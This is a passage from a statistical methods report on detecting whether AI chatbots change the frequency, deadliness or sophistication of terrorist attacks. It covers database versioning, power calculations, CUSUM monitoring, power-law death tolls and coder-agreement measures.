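Some evidence may have disappeared before the 2023 cases are re-examined, for example because police returned a phone or a company deleted an account. Re-examination would then still undercount AI use in 2023 and exaggerate the increase. Analysts can instead count only the 2025 cases that investigators would have discovered with the less thorough methods of 2023, and compare that count with the original 2023 total. This discards information, but it does not depend on evidence that no longer exists.

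### Keeping dated versions

All these corrections depend on knowing what was public at a given time. Broekaert and Webber published their account of 2025's AI-related plots and attacks on December 24, 2025, about five months before the reports that linked ChatGPT to the Red Fort bombing, so they had no public evidence for including that attack. Comparing their list with a list of 2026 cases compiled at Christmas 2026 would be reasonably fair, but using a list compiled in 2028 would give the 2026 cases far more time to emerge.

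A database should therefore save a permanent copy of itself at regular intervals. The AI Incident Database already offers an edit history for its entries and a download of the complete database. Each entry should include at least the dates when the attack happened, when AI use was first reported, and when the case entered the database. Confusing these dates can put an attack in the wrong period. For example, the web address of the OECD monitor's entry on the Red Fort bombing contains a date in May 2026, when the news appeared, so sorting cases by that date would place the bombing two quarters late.

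Frozen copies also preserve a record of revisions. When it announced the Palm Springs charges, the Justice Department (2025) noted that a criminal complaint is merely an allegation. A court may later reject a claim about AI, or chat logs may show that the chatbot refused to help, and the case would then move to a lower code or leave the count. If editors replace the old entry, nobody can later calculate how often early reports were wrong. Xiang and Zhu had a similar problem. Their source had kept the dates of reports but not earlier versions of the dates on which outbreaks began, so they could reconstruct when each outbreak became visible but not the start date officials had first assigned to it.

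## How large a change the numbers could reveal, and how soon

Even with a complete record of attacks, the yearly count would vary by chance because, for example, one plotter falls ill and another picks January instead of December. An effect of AI has to be large enough to stand out from this variation. With about 50 attacks a year in the West, only a very large effect would be detectable quickly.

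### The smallest rise a yearly count can reveal

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which assumes that attacks happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the expected number of attacks is μ, the probability of exactly k attacks is

e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

In this model the variance equals the mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. The Institute for Economics & Peace recorded 53 attacks in the West in 2025. If the true mean were 53, the standard deviation would be about 7.3, and about 95 percent of years would have between 39 and 68 attacks.

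To compare two periods, analysts take the ratio of the counts and work with its natural logarithm, which varies more symmetrically than the ratio itself. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the expected counts, the standard error of the log rate ratio is approximately

√(1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂)

In practice, analysts use the observed counts in place of the expected ones. The West had 52 attacks in 2024 and 53 in 2025, a ratio of 1.02 with a standard error of 0.195 on the log scale. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 1.49, so the counts are compatible with anything from a 30 percent fall in the underlying rate to a 49 percent rise.

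A test at the 5 percent level reports a change when the log ratio is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the first year had exactly 53 attacks, the second would need at least 76. But if the true rate had risen to 76, the count would fall short of that mark about half the time. To have 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, the true log ratio must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cutoff. The minimum detectable effect is therefore the R that solves

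ln R = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/53 + 1/(53R))

Attacks would have to rise by about 63 percent, from 53 in one year to about 86 in the next, for an analyst comparing the two years to be reasonably sure of detecting the increase.

A one-year comparison would detect a 10 percent rise, as in the earlier example of chatbot users, only about 7 percent of the time. The observed rise would have to be roughly 40 percent or more to count as significant, so a study that did detect the effect would overstate it about fourfold. If a fifth of would-be attackers use chatbots, total attacks would rise by 63 percent only if chatbots made their users about four times as likely to attack.

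Adding years of data improves detection only slowly. To detect a 10 percent rise with 80 percent power, an analyst would need about 31 years of data on each side of the change. If the change came at the start of 2023, the data would have to run from 1992 to 2053, but TerrorismTracker's records begin only in 2007. The analyst also couldn't plausibly hold everything else constant over those 62 years.

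### When the underlying rate moves

The underlying rate of terrorism changes as wars start, extremist movements grow and collapse, and police get better or worse at stopping plots. Attack counts therefore vary more than they would at a constant rate. This extra variation is called overdispersion, and it causes false positives when a Poisson test is used to detect a change.

In the West, for example, attacks rose from 32 in 2023 to 52 in 2024, but the 2024 total was about the same as the 2022 total, so 2023 may only have been an unusually quiet year. A researcher who compared only 2023 and 2024 could still report a statistically significant 63 percent rise just as chatbots were spreading, because the probability of so large a difference by chance is about 3 percent in a simple Poisson test.

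The standard remedy is the negative binomial model, in which each year first draws its own underlying rate and then produces a Poisson count around it. The variance becomes

μ + αμ²

where α is the square of the proportional variation in the underlying rate. If the rate typically varies by 30 percent from year to year, α is 0.3², or 0.09. For an average of 53 attacks the variance is then 53 + 0.09 × 53² ≈ 306, and the standard deviation is 17.5 instead of 7.3. Ordinary years would range from roughly 25 to 90 attacks.

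The standard error of the log ratio grows too, because each of the two years adds 0.09 to the sum under the root:

√(1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + 0.09 + 0.09)

With this standard error, a one-year comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise only if attacks reach about 3.5 times their former level, going from 53 to about 188 a year. That would be more than the West had in 2017, its worst year since at least 2007.

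Assuming that the underlying rate varies by 30 percent is not pessimistic. The West averaged 76 attacks a year from 2007 to 2025, but four of those 19 years had 176, 32, 52 and 53. Even if the other 15 years had all been identical, the standard deviation would be 27, three times what the Poisson model predicts. After subtracting chance variation, the standard deviation of the underlying rate must have been at least a third of its average.

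Part of that variation was a gradual rise and fall that peaked in 2017, so neighboring years are probably more alike than distant ones. An analyst who used only 2023 to 2025 would estimate the variation at 21 percent, and attacks would then have to rise to about 2.6 times their old level for the one-year comparison to detect the change. But three years are far too few to estimate α well, and a researcher who estimated it from a period with little variation could unintentionally make a result significant.

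The next table gives the years of data needed on each side of the change to detect it with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, starting from 53 attacks a year.

| True rise in attacks | Chance variation only | Underlying rate also varies by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 years | 187 years |
| 25% | 5.4 years | 34 years |
| 50% | 1.5 years | 10 years |
| 100% | 0.5 years | 3.4 years |

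These figures are optimistic because they treat α as known and each year's rate as unrelated to the last. They also require equal periods before and after chatbots, but a study done now would have more years before than after. With ten years before and three after, the minimum detectable rise is about 26 percent if attack counts vary only by chance, and 80 percent if the underlying rate also varies by 30 percent.

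Researchers can reduce α by explaining some of the variation. If they know that a war raised attacks in certain years, they can include the war in the model, and only the unexplained variation then makes a change harder to detect. They would have to name such explanations in the registered plan.

### Imitation and campaigns

Attacks also cluster because one leads to another. An attacker may copy someone he saw on the news, or a group may carry out a campaign of arson over a few weeks. Because such events are not independent, 53 attacks provide less information than 53 separate decisions to attack would.

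Statisticians describe clusters of attacks with self-exciting models, in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of more. *Self-exciting hurdle models for terrorist activity* (2012) applied one to daily attacks in Indonesia from 1994 through 2007. Most days had no attack, but some had several coordinated ones, so the model first estimates whether a day has any attack (the "hurdle") and then how many. The paper uses this design instead of a common alternative, which assumes that some days with no recorded attack had attacks nobody observed, because attacks are usually rare rather than hidden. The alternative may fit counts of AI use better, since a month with no known case may well contain hidden ones.

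Later work applies the idea to larger datasets. *Endogenous and Exogenous Effects in Contagion and Diffusion Models of Terrorist Activity* (2016) shows that contagion and diffusion models, two common accounts of how violence spreads, are both types of self-exciting process. In *Endogenous and exogenous effects in self-exciting process models of terrorist activity* (2025), Ruggeri, Porter and White allowed the strength of the triggering to vary and fitted their model to Global Terrorism Database records from 2000 to 2013.

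Suppose, as a simple case, that each attack directly triggers an average of b others, which can trigger more in turn. Each original attack then leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − b) attacks, including itself. Over periods much longer than a cluster lasts, the variance of the count is about 1 ÷ (1 − b)² times the mean. If b is 0.3, the variance is about twice the Poisson value, and the minimum detectable rise between two years increases from 63 percent to about 96 percent.

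Counting a coordinated set of attacks as one event removes some of this clustering. It doesn't remove the clustering caused by strangers imitating each other, because nobody can say for certain who copied whom.

### Why worldwide counts do not help

The world had more than 50 times as many attacks as the West in 2025. If chance were the only source of variation, comparing worldwide totals for two such years could detect a change of 7 to 8 percent, so an effect of 10 percent would be visible within two years.

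The worldwide number of terrorist attacks fell by 22 percent between 2024 and 2025. That is about ten standard errors under a Poisson model, so chance did not cause the drop. Other factors change the worldwide count far more than chance does, and counting more attacks does not average them out. If yearly changes of that size were typical, worldwide attacks would have to double before an analyst could distinguish the increase from ordinary variation with 80 percent power.

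Under the same assumptions for all four populations, a larger count does little to help detect a change when the underlying rate itself varies. The last two columns give the level that attacks would have to reach, relative to the year before, for 80 percent power.

| Population | Attacks in 2025 | Chance variation only | Underlying rate also varies by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | 2.5 times | 4.3 times |
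| European Union | 25 | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |
| The West | 53 | 1.6 times | 3.5 times |
| World | 2,944 | 1.07 times | 3.3 times |

The values for the United States are rough, because the formula is less accurate for small counts. In the last column, raising the count from 13 attacks to 2,944 lowers the requirement only from 4.3 to 3.3. A larger count would not lower it further, because the 3.3 comes entirely from movement in the underlying rate.

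Public health data show that a modest increase can be detected when counts are large and the underlying rate is easier to predict. Rogerson and Yamada, in *Approaches to Syndromic Surveillance When Data Consist of Small Regional Counts*, studied lower respiratory infections at clinics in the Boston area. Cases averaged 33.4 a day from 1996 to 1998 and 36.8 a day over the first 303 days of 1999, a rise of 10 percent. Their method easily detected the rise in many parts of the region. They had about 11,000 cases in those ten months and could model how visits varied with the seasons and on weekends. Terrorism researchers have far fewer events to count and no similarly predictable pattern to model.

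### Attacks that almost never happen

Many people worry less about a 10 percent rise in stabbings than about an attack so deadly that it has rarely or never happened. The usual comparison of counts is useless when both counts are zero, but a run of years without such an attack still puts an upper limit on the rate.

If such attacks happen at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). This falls to 5 percent when λn is 3.0, so n years without an attack are compatible, at the 95 percent level, with any rate up to about 3/n a year. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same "rule of three" to surgeons. A surgeon who has seen no cases of a complication in 100 operations should still allow for a risk of up to 3 percent.

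ChatGPT has been public for about four years. If no attack of a given type has happened in that time, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. If such an attack used to happen once every 50 years (an invented figure), four years without one would be compatible with anything from no effect to a rate about 37 times as high, which makes it very weak evidence that AI is safe.

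A single attack would be weak evidence too. If attacks happen once every 50 years on average, the chance of at least one in a four-year period is about 8 percent, so one attack would not meet the usual standard of statistical significance. The chance of two or more is only 0.3 percent, so the change would be statistically clear only after a second disastrous attack.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticizes the rule of three, arguing that an upper limit chosen out of caution can mislead when used in a later calculation. An official who treated 0.75 attacks a year as a forecast would expect seven or eight in the next decade, after a period with none. The paper advises researchers to use what they know, because "it is better to be candid than conservative," and recommends Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior, meaning a stated belief about the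 rate before seeing the data.

When there have been no attacks, the estimated rate depends heavily on the prior. After four years without an attack, two common priors meant to express ignorance give average estimates of 0.25 and 0.125 attacks a year. A prior worth one attack in 50 years gives an estimate that seems more sensible, one attack in 54 years, or 0.019 a year. But this prior largely assumes that AI has no effect, because it carries the rate from before chatbots into the present. A fairer prior would also include the possibility that AI has raised the rate severalfold, with a probability that the analyst states and defends. Four years without an attack would lower that probability only a little.

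### Why repeated checking creates false alarms

This section has so far assumed that an analyst compares two fixed periods with a single test. A government would rather check the figures every month and act as soon as they change, but each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real change.

*Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes the classic demonstration from medical trials. McPherson showed that testing accumulating data ten times at the 5 percent level raises the overall chance of a false positive to nearly 20 percent. The increase is smaller than ten unrelated tests would produce because each check reuses data from earlier patients. Testing forever at the 5 percent level makes a false positive practically certain. Using a 1.07 percent level for each of the ten checks brings the overall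 chance back to 5 percent. McPherson also told researchers to fix the number and timing of checks in advance.

Vaccine safety researchers have a version for continuous monitoring, in which they check for side effects every week. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, compare the number of events so far, c, with the number expected, μ, by calculating

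(μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

whenever c is above μ. They raise an alarm if the result reaches a critical value, which they chose so that the chance of any false alarm during the whole monitoring period is 5 percent. The period ends when the expected number of events reaches a limit set beforehand.

With a limit of 50 expected events, or just over 11 months of Western attacks, the critical value is 3.82. After six months, the expected number is 26.5, and it takes 42 attacks to raise an alarm. A single test planned for that date would need only 36. The extra six are needed because the monitoring can stop at any moment.

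According to Kulldorff and Silva's tables, if the attack rate doubled, monitoring would almost certainly raise an alarm before reaching its limit. The average delay would be the time in which about nine attacks are expected at the normal rate, which is two months in the West. A 50 percent rise would have an 80 percent chance of being detected, with an average delay of about 20 expected attacks, or between four and five months. Requiring at least three to six attacks before raising an alarm usually makes detection both more likely and faster, because very early alarms use up some of the permitted false positives.

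These delays are far shorter than the yearly comparison suggests, because the test checks only for a rise and assumes that the expected rate is known exactly. That assumption is very generous for terrorism.

### A monthly alarm for Western attacks

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can run indefinitely. It adds up the amount by which each month's count exceeds a reference value, and it returns to zero whenever the sum would turn negative. With X for the month's attacks and k for the reference value,

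new sum = max(0, old sum + X − k)

The analyst raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold, h. Health officials use the method to look for outbreaks. *Using statistical methods and genotyping to detect tuberculosis outbreaks*, for instance, applied it to monthly cases in individual counties. It lists the three choices an analyst has to make: the background rate, the increase worth detecting, and the acceptable average time between false alarms.

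Fifty-three attacks a year is 4.42 a month, and a doubling would be 8.83. The standard formula for the reference value is the difference between the two rates divided by the logarithm of their ratio:

k = (8.83 − 4.42) ÷ ln 2 ≈ 6.4

The value lies between the normal rate and the doubled rate, so the sum tends to fall when the rate is normal and rise after it doubles. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the next four months have 4, 9, 8 and 10 attacks. The sum is 0 after the first month, then 2.6, 4.2 and 7.8, so it passes the threshold and triggers the alarm in the fourth month.

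How often such a chart gives an alarm follows from the probabilities of moving from one value of the sum to another. Knoth, in *pois.cusum.arl*, provides free software for this calculation, which uses a method that Lucas published in 1985. For a reference value of 6.4, a threshold of 5 and a sum that starts at zero, the averages are:

| True change in the attack rate | Average time until an alarm |
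|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 177 months |
| 10% rise | 74 months |
| 50% rise | 8.5 months |
| 100% rise | 2.9 months |

The chart would detect a doubling of the attack rate in about three months, after about 25 attacks. It would take about six years to detect a 10 percent rise, and an alarm would then be only weak evidence of a rise, because alarms would be only 2.4 times as frequent as with no change. Retuning the chart to look for smaller rises would help somewhat, but it would not replace the decades of data that the earlier calculation showed were necessary.

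False alarms come at irregular intervals, so even with an average of 177 months (almost 15 years) between them, there is about a 29 percent chance of one in the first five years. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but also delays real ones.

Analysts can also update a chart after every attack instead of waiting for the end of the month. Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM Design for Detection of Event-rate Increases for a Poisson Process*, uses the time between events and starts the sum halfway to the threshold so that the chart responds quickly at first. In Bourke's example for a doubling of the rate, the chart gives a false alarm every 100 events on average and detects the change after about eight. For Western attacks, it would detect a doubling in less than a month, but it would also give a false alarm about every 23 months, which a ministry could mistake for a sign of AI's influence.

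### When the expected rate is wrong

These intervals assume that the analyst knows the normal rate. An estimate from a single year with 53 attacks has a standard error of about 14 percent, even without overdispersion. If the true normal rate were 10 percent higher than the chart assumes, false alarms would come every 74 months instead of every 177, because a baseline set 10 percent too low looks the same on the chart as a 10 percent rise in attacks.

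In *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026) study this problem for diseases with few cases. They cite a recommendation to use at least 200 baseline periods, or almost 17 years of monthly counts, but find that even this is not enough when counts are very low. In every setting they simulated, a chart that ignored uncertainty in the estimated baseline rate had a 40 to 60 percent chance of giving false alarms more often than intended. If the baseline contains no events, the usual method sets the threshold at zero, so the first event raises an alarm.

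They raise the threshold until the intended interval between false alarms holds with high probability, whatever the true rate is. They tested this method on cases of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among travelers from 2017 to 2023. With some expert knowledge added, it detected nine major outbreaks and gave one false alarm. A terrorism chart could use the same correction, but it would take longer to detect a change.

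The monthly chart would still assume a constant normal rate, and overdispersion breaks that assumption. If the underlying rate were 30 percent above average for reasons unrelated to AI, as in an ordinary bad year, the chart would give an alarm after about 20 months on average. Several such years in a row would almost guarantee one. Rogerson and Yamada let the expected count change over time, so that a predictable rise does not add to the sum. They warn that when the expected counts are poorly modeled, the alarms reflect the model's errors more than any real problem. Seasonal changes are easy to include because they repeat every year, but nobody can forecast the next war or extremist movement that way.

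Monitoring several series at once produces more false alarms. If analysts ran 20 separate charts, one for each country or type of attack, and each averaged one false alarm every 177 months, the first would come after about nine months on average. Rogerson and Yamada monitored 287 districts daily for 303 days. To keep the chance of any false alarm to 5 percent, they had to set each district's average interval between false alarms at about 1.7 million days. A threshold that strict makes small changes in a single district very hard to detect.

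Late reports also delay detection. If attacks double but only 70 percent of them reach the database by the end of the month, and nobody corrects the earlier counts, the chart receives about 6.2 attacks a month, slightly below its reference value. The average detection delay then grows from three months to about a year. Analysts should rerun the whole chart each month with the latest version of every past count and use a baseline recorded after the same reporting delay.

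## Measuring deadliness and sophistication

Tests of how often attacks happen would miss AI's effect if a chatbot helped the same 53 attackers a year kill more people or use methods that were once too difficult for them. Total deaths are an unreliable measure of deadliness because they depend heavily on the year's one or two worst attacks.

### Two attacks in one year

Of the West's 57 terrorism deaths in 2025, 14 occurred in the New Orleans truck attack and 15 in the Bondi Beach shooting.

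| The West | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 176 | 146 | 0.83 |
| 2024 | 52 | 15 | 0.29 |
| 2025 | 53 | 57 | 1.08 |
| 2025 without New Orleans and Bondi Beach | 51 | 28 | 0.55 |

Excluding these two attacks reduces the rise in deaths since 2024 from 280 percent to 87 percent. Deaths per attack were higher in 2025 than in 2017 with the two attacks included, but lower without them.

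Analysts can't simply discard the worst attacks, because AI's help may matter most in those. If they leave some out to see how much the result changes, they should apply the same rule to every year. Worldwide, the Hamas attack of October 7 accounted for 1,150 of the 8,654 deaths in 2023. Without that attack, deaths rose by 3 percent, from 7,504 in 2023 to 7,714 in 2024, according to figures from the Institute for Economics & Peace, although the Institute writes that the underlying decline continued after allowing for it. If the deadliest attack of 2024, which killed 237 people, is also left out, deaths fell by less than half a percent.

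### The power law

Death tolls vary so much because they have a heavy tail, meaning that attacks many times deadlier than the average are rare but not extraordinarily so. The usual model is a power law, in which the probability that an attack kills at least x people is

P(at least x) = (x ÷ m)^−(α − 1)

Here m is the death toll above which the law holds, P is the probability among attacks that kill at least m people, and α sets how quickly large attacks become rare. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

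Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, fitted this model to 9,101 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to mid-2006. They estimated α at 2.38 for attacks that killed 12 or more people. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used 13,274 deadly attacks through 2007 and estimated α at 2.4 for attacks that killed at least 10. With an α of 2.4, the probability that an attack kills at least a given number of people falls to 38 percent (2^−1.4) of its previous value each time that number doubles. Of the attacks that kill at least 10 people, about 38 percent would kill at least 20, 4 percent at least 100, and one in 630 at least 1,000.

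Clauset and Woodard then asked whether the attack on New York on September 11, 2001, was a freak event. They removed it from the data, fitted the curve to the rest, and calculated the chance of an attack that killed at least 2,749 people, the toll in their database. The chance was about 0.000027 per deadly attack. Over the whole period, the chance of at least one was therefore

1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 ≈ 0.30

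Two other heavy-tailed curves fit the data about as well and give 11 and 19 percent. A version of the power law that also allows for uncertainty about m gives 35 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 18 to 67 percent. The estimates differ widely because there have been too few large attacks to distinguish the curves, but an attack of that size is not a statistical outlier under any of them.

The calculation treats attacks as independent draws from one unchanging worldwide process. Statisticians who discussed the paper questioned this assumption (Paddock, 2013, *Editorial*). The world also changed during the period. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026), which uses a related database, attributes most of the increase in terrorism deaths after 2001 to the insurgency in Iraq. Clauset and Woodard accept that the assumption cannot be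 strictly true, but got similar results from data ending in 1998.

If the assumption is roughly right, more attacks of any size mean a higher chance of a catastrophe. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4 to 12 percent chance of another attack as deadly as September 11 if the world had 400 deadly attacks a year, and 19 to 46 percent if it had 2,000. An increase in ordinary attacks due to AI would therefore be a sign that extreme attacks had become more likely too, unless the additional attackers were less capable than the rest.

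### Why the average settles slowly

In Clauset and colleagues' data, deadly attacks killed an average of 4.35 people, with a standard deviation of 31.58. The standard deviation tends to keep growing as more attacks are added to the sample, because a larger one eventually occurs. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that a power law has infinite variance when α is 3 or less. With an α of 2.4, ten times as many attacks would make the largest one about five times as deadly. At the same α, the deadliest tenth of the attacks above m would account for about half of the deaths from those attacks.

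The average settles slowly for the same reason. For ordinary measurements such as people's heights, four times as much data halves the typical error of the average. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) gives the corresponding rule for a class of heavy-tailed distributions that sums of power-law quantities approach. For an α of 2.4, the rule implies that the error shrinks only as n^−0.29, where n is the number of attacks, so halving it takes about 11 times as much data. An analyst with three years of attacks would need about 34 years in all. Taleb also finds that sums of plain power-law quantities approach these distributions slowly.

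The problem may be worse in the rich countries of the OECD. Counting deaths and injuries together, Clauset and colleagues estimated α at 2.02 there, compared with 2.51 elsewhere. The standard error of the OECD estimate was 0.09, so the true value could be below 2, where even the mean is infinite. Real casualties cannot be infinite, but a sample average from such a distribution is a poor guide to the average of the next sample.

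Most samples of attacks contain no giant attack, so they understate the long-run average number of deaths per attack. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that the true mean size of wars and other large violent conflicts is at least three times the observed mean, and warns against reading trends into yearly changes. The factor of three may not apply to terrorism, but the same error can occur. If the years before chatbots lack a giant attack and the years after include one, the average will jump even if AI had nothing to do with it.

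Controlling for political conditions may not help much. Clauset and colleagues took a standard model of how many attacks countries suffer, based on factors such as income and government constraints, and used it to predict deaths per attack. Its highest prediction for any attack was below 10 deaths.

### Steadier measures

Several other measures depend less on the worst attack:

| Measure | Change it could reveal | Main weakness |
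|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that kill anyone | More attackers succeed in killing | Counts one death the same as 15 |
| Share that kill at least a fixed number | Large attacks become more common | Few attacks qualify |
| Median casualties, by method | A typical attack with that method does more harm | Needs enough attacks with each method |
| Share of devices that function | Attackers become more technically competent | Nobody may report a device that failed |
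| Completion rate | More plots reach the day of the attack | Depends on what police count as a plot |

Clauset and Woodard's data provide a good test of the second measure. The number of deadly attacks a year rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mainly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least 10 people stayed at about 8 percent. An analyst tracking that share would not have mistaken the increase in attacks for a change in how deadly each attack was.

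The median number of people killed or injured is more informative than the median death toll, which stays at zero as long as most attacks kill nobody. Terrorists killed 15 people in the West in 2024, so at least 37 of the 52 attacks killed nobody and the median death toll was zero. Analysts should calculate the median number killed or injured separately for each attack method. Methods differ greatly in how many people they hurt, so a switch between them would move the overall median even if no method had become deadlier.

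Erroneous records also affect a median less than a mean. Clauset and colleagues' data include 19 attacks with chemical or biological agents, with an average of 274 people killed or injured. The entry for the Tokyo sarin attack lists 5,012 casualties, which they consider erroneously high. The average for the other 18 attacks is about 11.

Another option is to average the logarithms of the death tolls. If nine attacks each kill one person and a tenth kills 15, the ordinary average is 2.4 deaths and the average based on logarithms is 1.3. If the tenth kills 150 instead, the ordinary average rises to 15.9 and the logarithmic one to only 1.65. Clauset and colleagues found that the logarithmic average was largely stable over almost 40 years. It applies only to deadly attacks, since zero has no logarithm.

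The share of devices that work is the measure closest to what people fear from chatbots, which is that they help unskilled attackers build working devices. The denominator should include every device an attacker tried to set off, whether or not it hurt anybody. Devices that police seized beforehand should be counted separately, because nobody knows whether they would have worked. Some failed devices may never be recorded, so better reporting of failures could look like a decline in attackers' skill.

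The completion rate accounts for planned attacks that never happened. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023) argue in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* that executed attacks are an imperfect measure of terrorist activity because plots are often not carried out. But the completion rate also depends on the mix of attackers, as the EU's figures showed.

### Comparing two shares

Suppose that 30 percent of Western attacks killed somebody before chatbots and that the true share is now 45 percent. (Both numbers are invented.) With n attacks in each period, the standard error of the difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, is

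√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n)

As with rate ratios, 80 percent power requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, so

n = 2.8² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 160

The West has that many attacks in about three years, so the analyst would need about three years of data from before the change and three from after. Comparing one year before with one year after, with 53 attacks in each, would detect the change only a little over a third of the time.

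Detecting a 50 percent rise in average deaths would be much harder. By the same reasoning, with the worldwide standard deviation of 31.58, it would require about 3,300 deadly attacks in each period, even under the optimistic assumption that the standard deviation stays fixed. Shares also have an advantage over attack counts, because a war can double the number of attacks without changing the share that kill someone.

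Detecting changes in rarer outcomes takes more data. If the share of deadly attacks that kill at least 10 people rose by half, from 8.3 to 12.5 percent, an analyst would need about 840 deadly attacks in each period to detect the increase. A sample that large is feasible worldwide but not in the West.

### A score for sophistication

AI might improve attackers' planning without increasing casualties, for instance if police response improves at the same time. A sophistication score could detect the better planning. It should use only features that investigators can observe, and it should apply the same rule to every attack.

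Teun van Dongen created a Terrorist Attack Complexity Index for 21 jihadist attacks in the EU, according to Cision's *Was the apprehension of the Birmingham suicide bombers inevitable?*, a press release from his publisher. Signs of complexity in the index include travel, reconnaissance, crimes committed during preparation, newly learned skills and contact between attackers. The attackers had training in 10 of the 11 most complex attacks.

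Contact between attackers is a poor measure of sophistication in studies of chatbots. If a chatbot replaces an accomplice, a lone attacker can carry out a plan that used to take two people, but the attack will score lower because he contacted nobody. The score should depend on what the attack involved, regardless of how many people took part.

ProtectUK's *Complex attacks* (2022), guidance from British counter-terrorism police, distinguishes the complexity of an attack, meaning how attackers conduct it, from the sophistication of their method. A simple attack by one person on one target can use a technically difficult method, so the following score has separate items for coordination and technical difficulty. Each item is worth 0 to 2 points.

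| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | No sign of planning before the day | Some planning | Several distinct stages of planning |
| Coordinated parts | One action against one target | Two linked actions | Three or more linked actions |
| Technical difficulty | No special skill | Some practice or adaptation | Specialist skill |
| Concealment | Plans disclosed or easy to notice | Some effort to hide them | Sustained effort that succeeded |

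An attack with a kitchen knife, planned the same day and announced online, would score 0. The London bombings of July 7, 2005, in which a trained group struck several targets, would score near the maximum of 8. Opposite changes, such as better technique and worse secrecy, can cancel out in the total, so researchers should also publish the scores for the four items.

They should also record both the difficulty the attacker attempted and the difficulty he achieved. A novice who follows a chatbot's advice may try a method that requires specialist skill and fail completely. He would score 2 for attempted difficulty and 0 for achieved difficulty, and only the achieved score belongs in the total.

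Two studies used more detailed lists of behavior. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2017), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, applied 198 variables to 55 lone attackers and found that most were poor at keeping their plans secret. Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Suspicious preoperational activities and law enforcement interdiction of terrorist plots*, took a list of 16 categories of suspicious behavior designed for American police and tested it on cases from 1972 to 2013. Such lists can help define the four items, but with only about 50 Western attacks a year, testing every variable separately would produce many false alarms.

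### Keeping AI out of the score

Coders should not raise an attack's sophistication score just because the attacker used AI, since that would build the effect researchers want to test into the score. Suppose every attack deserves a 3, but coders add a point whenever the attacker used a chatbot. If the share of attackers who use chatbots grows from 10 to 50 percent, the average score rises from 3.1 to 3.5, even though no attack has become more sophisticated.

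Chat logs can inflate an attacker's score for preparation. An attacker who asks a chatbot about a target leaves a dated record of his planning, while one who asks a friend may leave none. The first then scores higher on preparation only because investigators know more about him. Coders can check for this by scoring preparation twice, once from the full file and once without evidence from chat logs.

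Two coders should score each attack independently, without knowing whether the attacker used AI. Someone else has to prepare the files, remove mentions of chatbots and put the cases in random order. Removing the year also helps, since a coder who sees "2025" may expect AI. Famous attacks will still be recognizable, so the coders should note which cases they recognized, and the analysts should check whether leaving those out changes the result.

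### Measuring agreement between coders

The simplest check is the percentage of cases on which the two coders agree, but this can be high by chance when one answer is very common. Suppose two coders each judge whether 100 attacks required specialist skill. They agree on "no" for 85 and "yes" for 5, and each says "yes" to a different half of the remaining 10. They agree in 90 percent of cases, but coders who each assigned the same 10 "yes" answers at random would agree in 82 percent on average (0.9² + 0.1²).

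Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Common rules of thumb set the minimum at 0.6 to 0.8, so these coders need clearer instructions. For items with three levels, a weighted kappa gives more weight to a disagreement between 0 and 2 than to one between 0 and 1.

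Poor agreement between coders also makes real changes harder to detect. If a quarter of the variation in scores comes from random coding errors, a study needs about a third more attacks to detect the same change. Coders can also agree and still be wrong, for example if they rely on the same mistaken news report. Lawfare, a national security publication, separates disputes about coding, the only kind kappa measures, from disputes about which incidents count as terrorism and what the data mean.

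### When the average falls but the harm rises

Every average in this section depends on who attacks. If AI enables less capable people to attempt attacks, they can pull the average down while adding to the harm. The following example uses invented numbers:

| | Attacks | Deaths per attack | Deaths | Attacks that kill anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 1.0 | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| With AI: the same attackers | 50 | 1.1 | 55 | 15 (30%) |
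| With AI: additional novices | 30 | 0.3 | 9 | 3 (10%) |
| With AI: everyone | 80 | 0.8 | 64 | 18 (22.5%) |

Suppose AI makes the original attackers 10 percent deadlier and causes 30 additional attacks, so that total deaths rise by 28 percent but deaths per attack fall by 20 percent. The share of attacks that kill anyone also falls, so using this steadier measure instead of the average does not solve the problem. Sophistication scores and the share of devices that function could fall in the same way. The completion rate could also fall if the newcomers are minors, because police foil minors' plots especially often.

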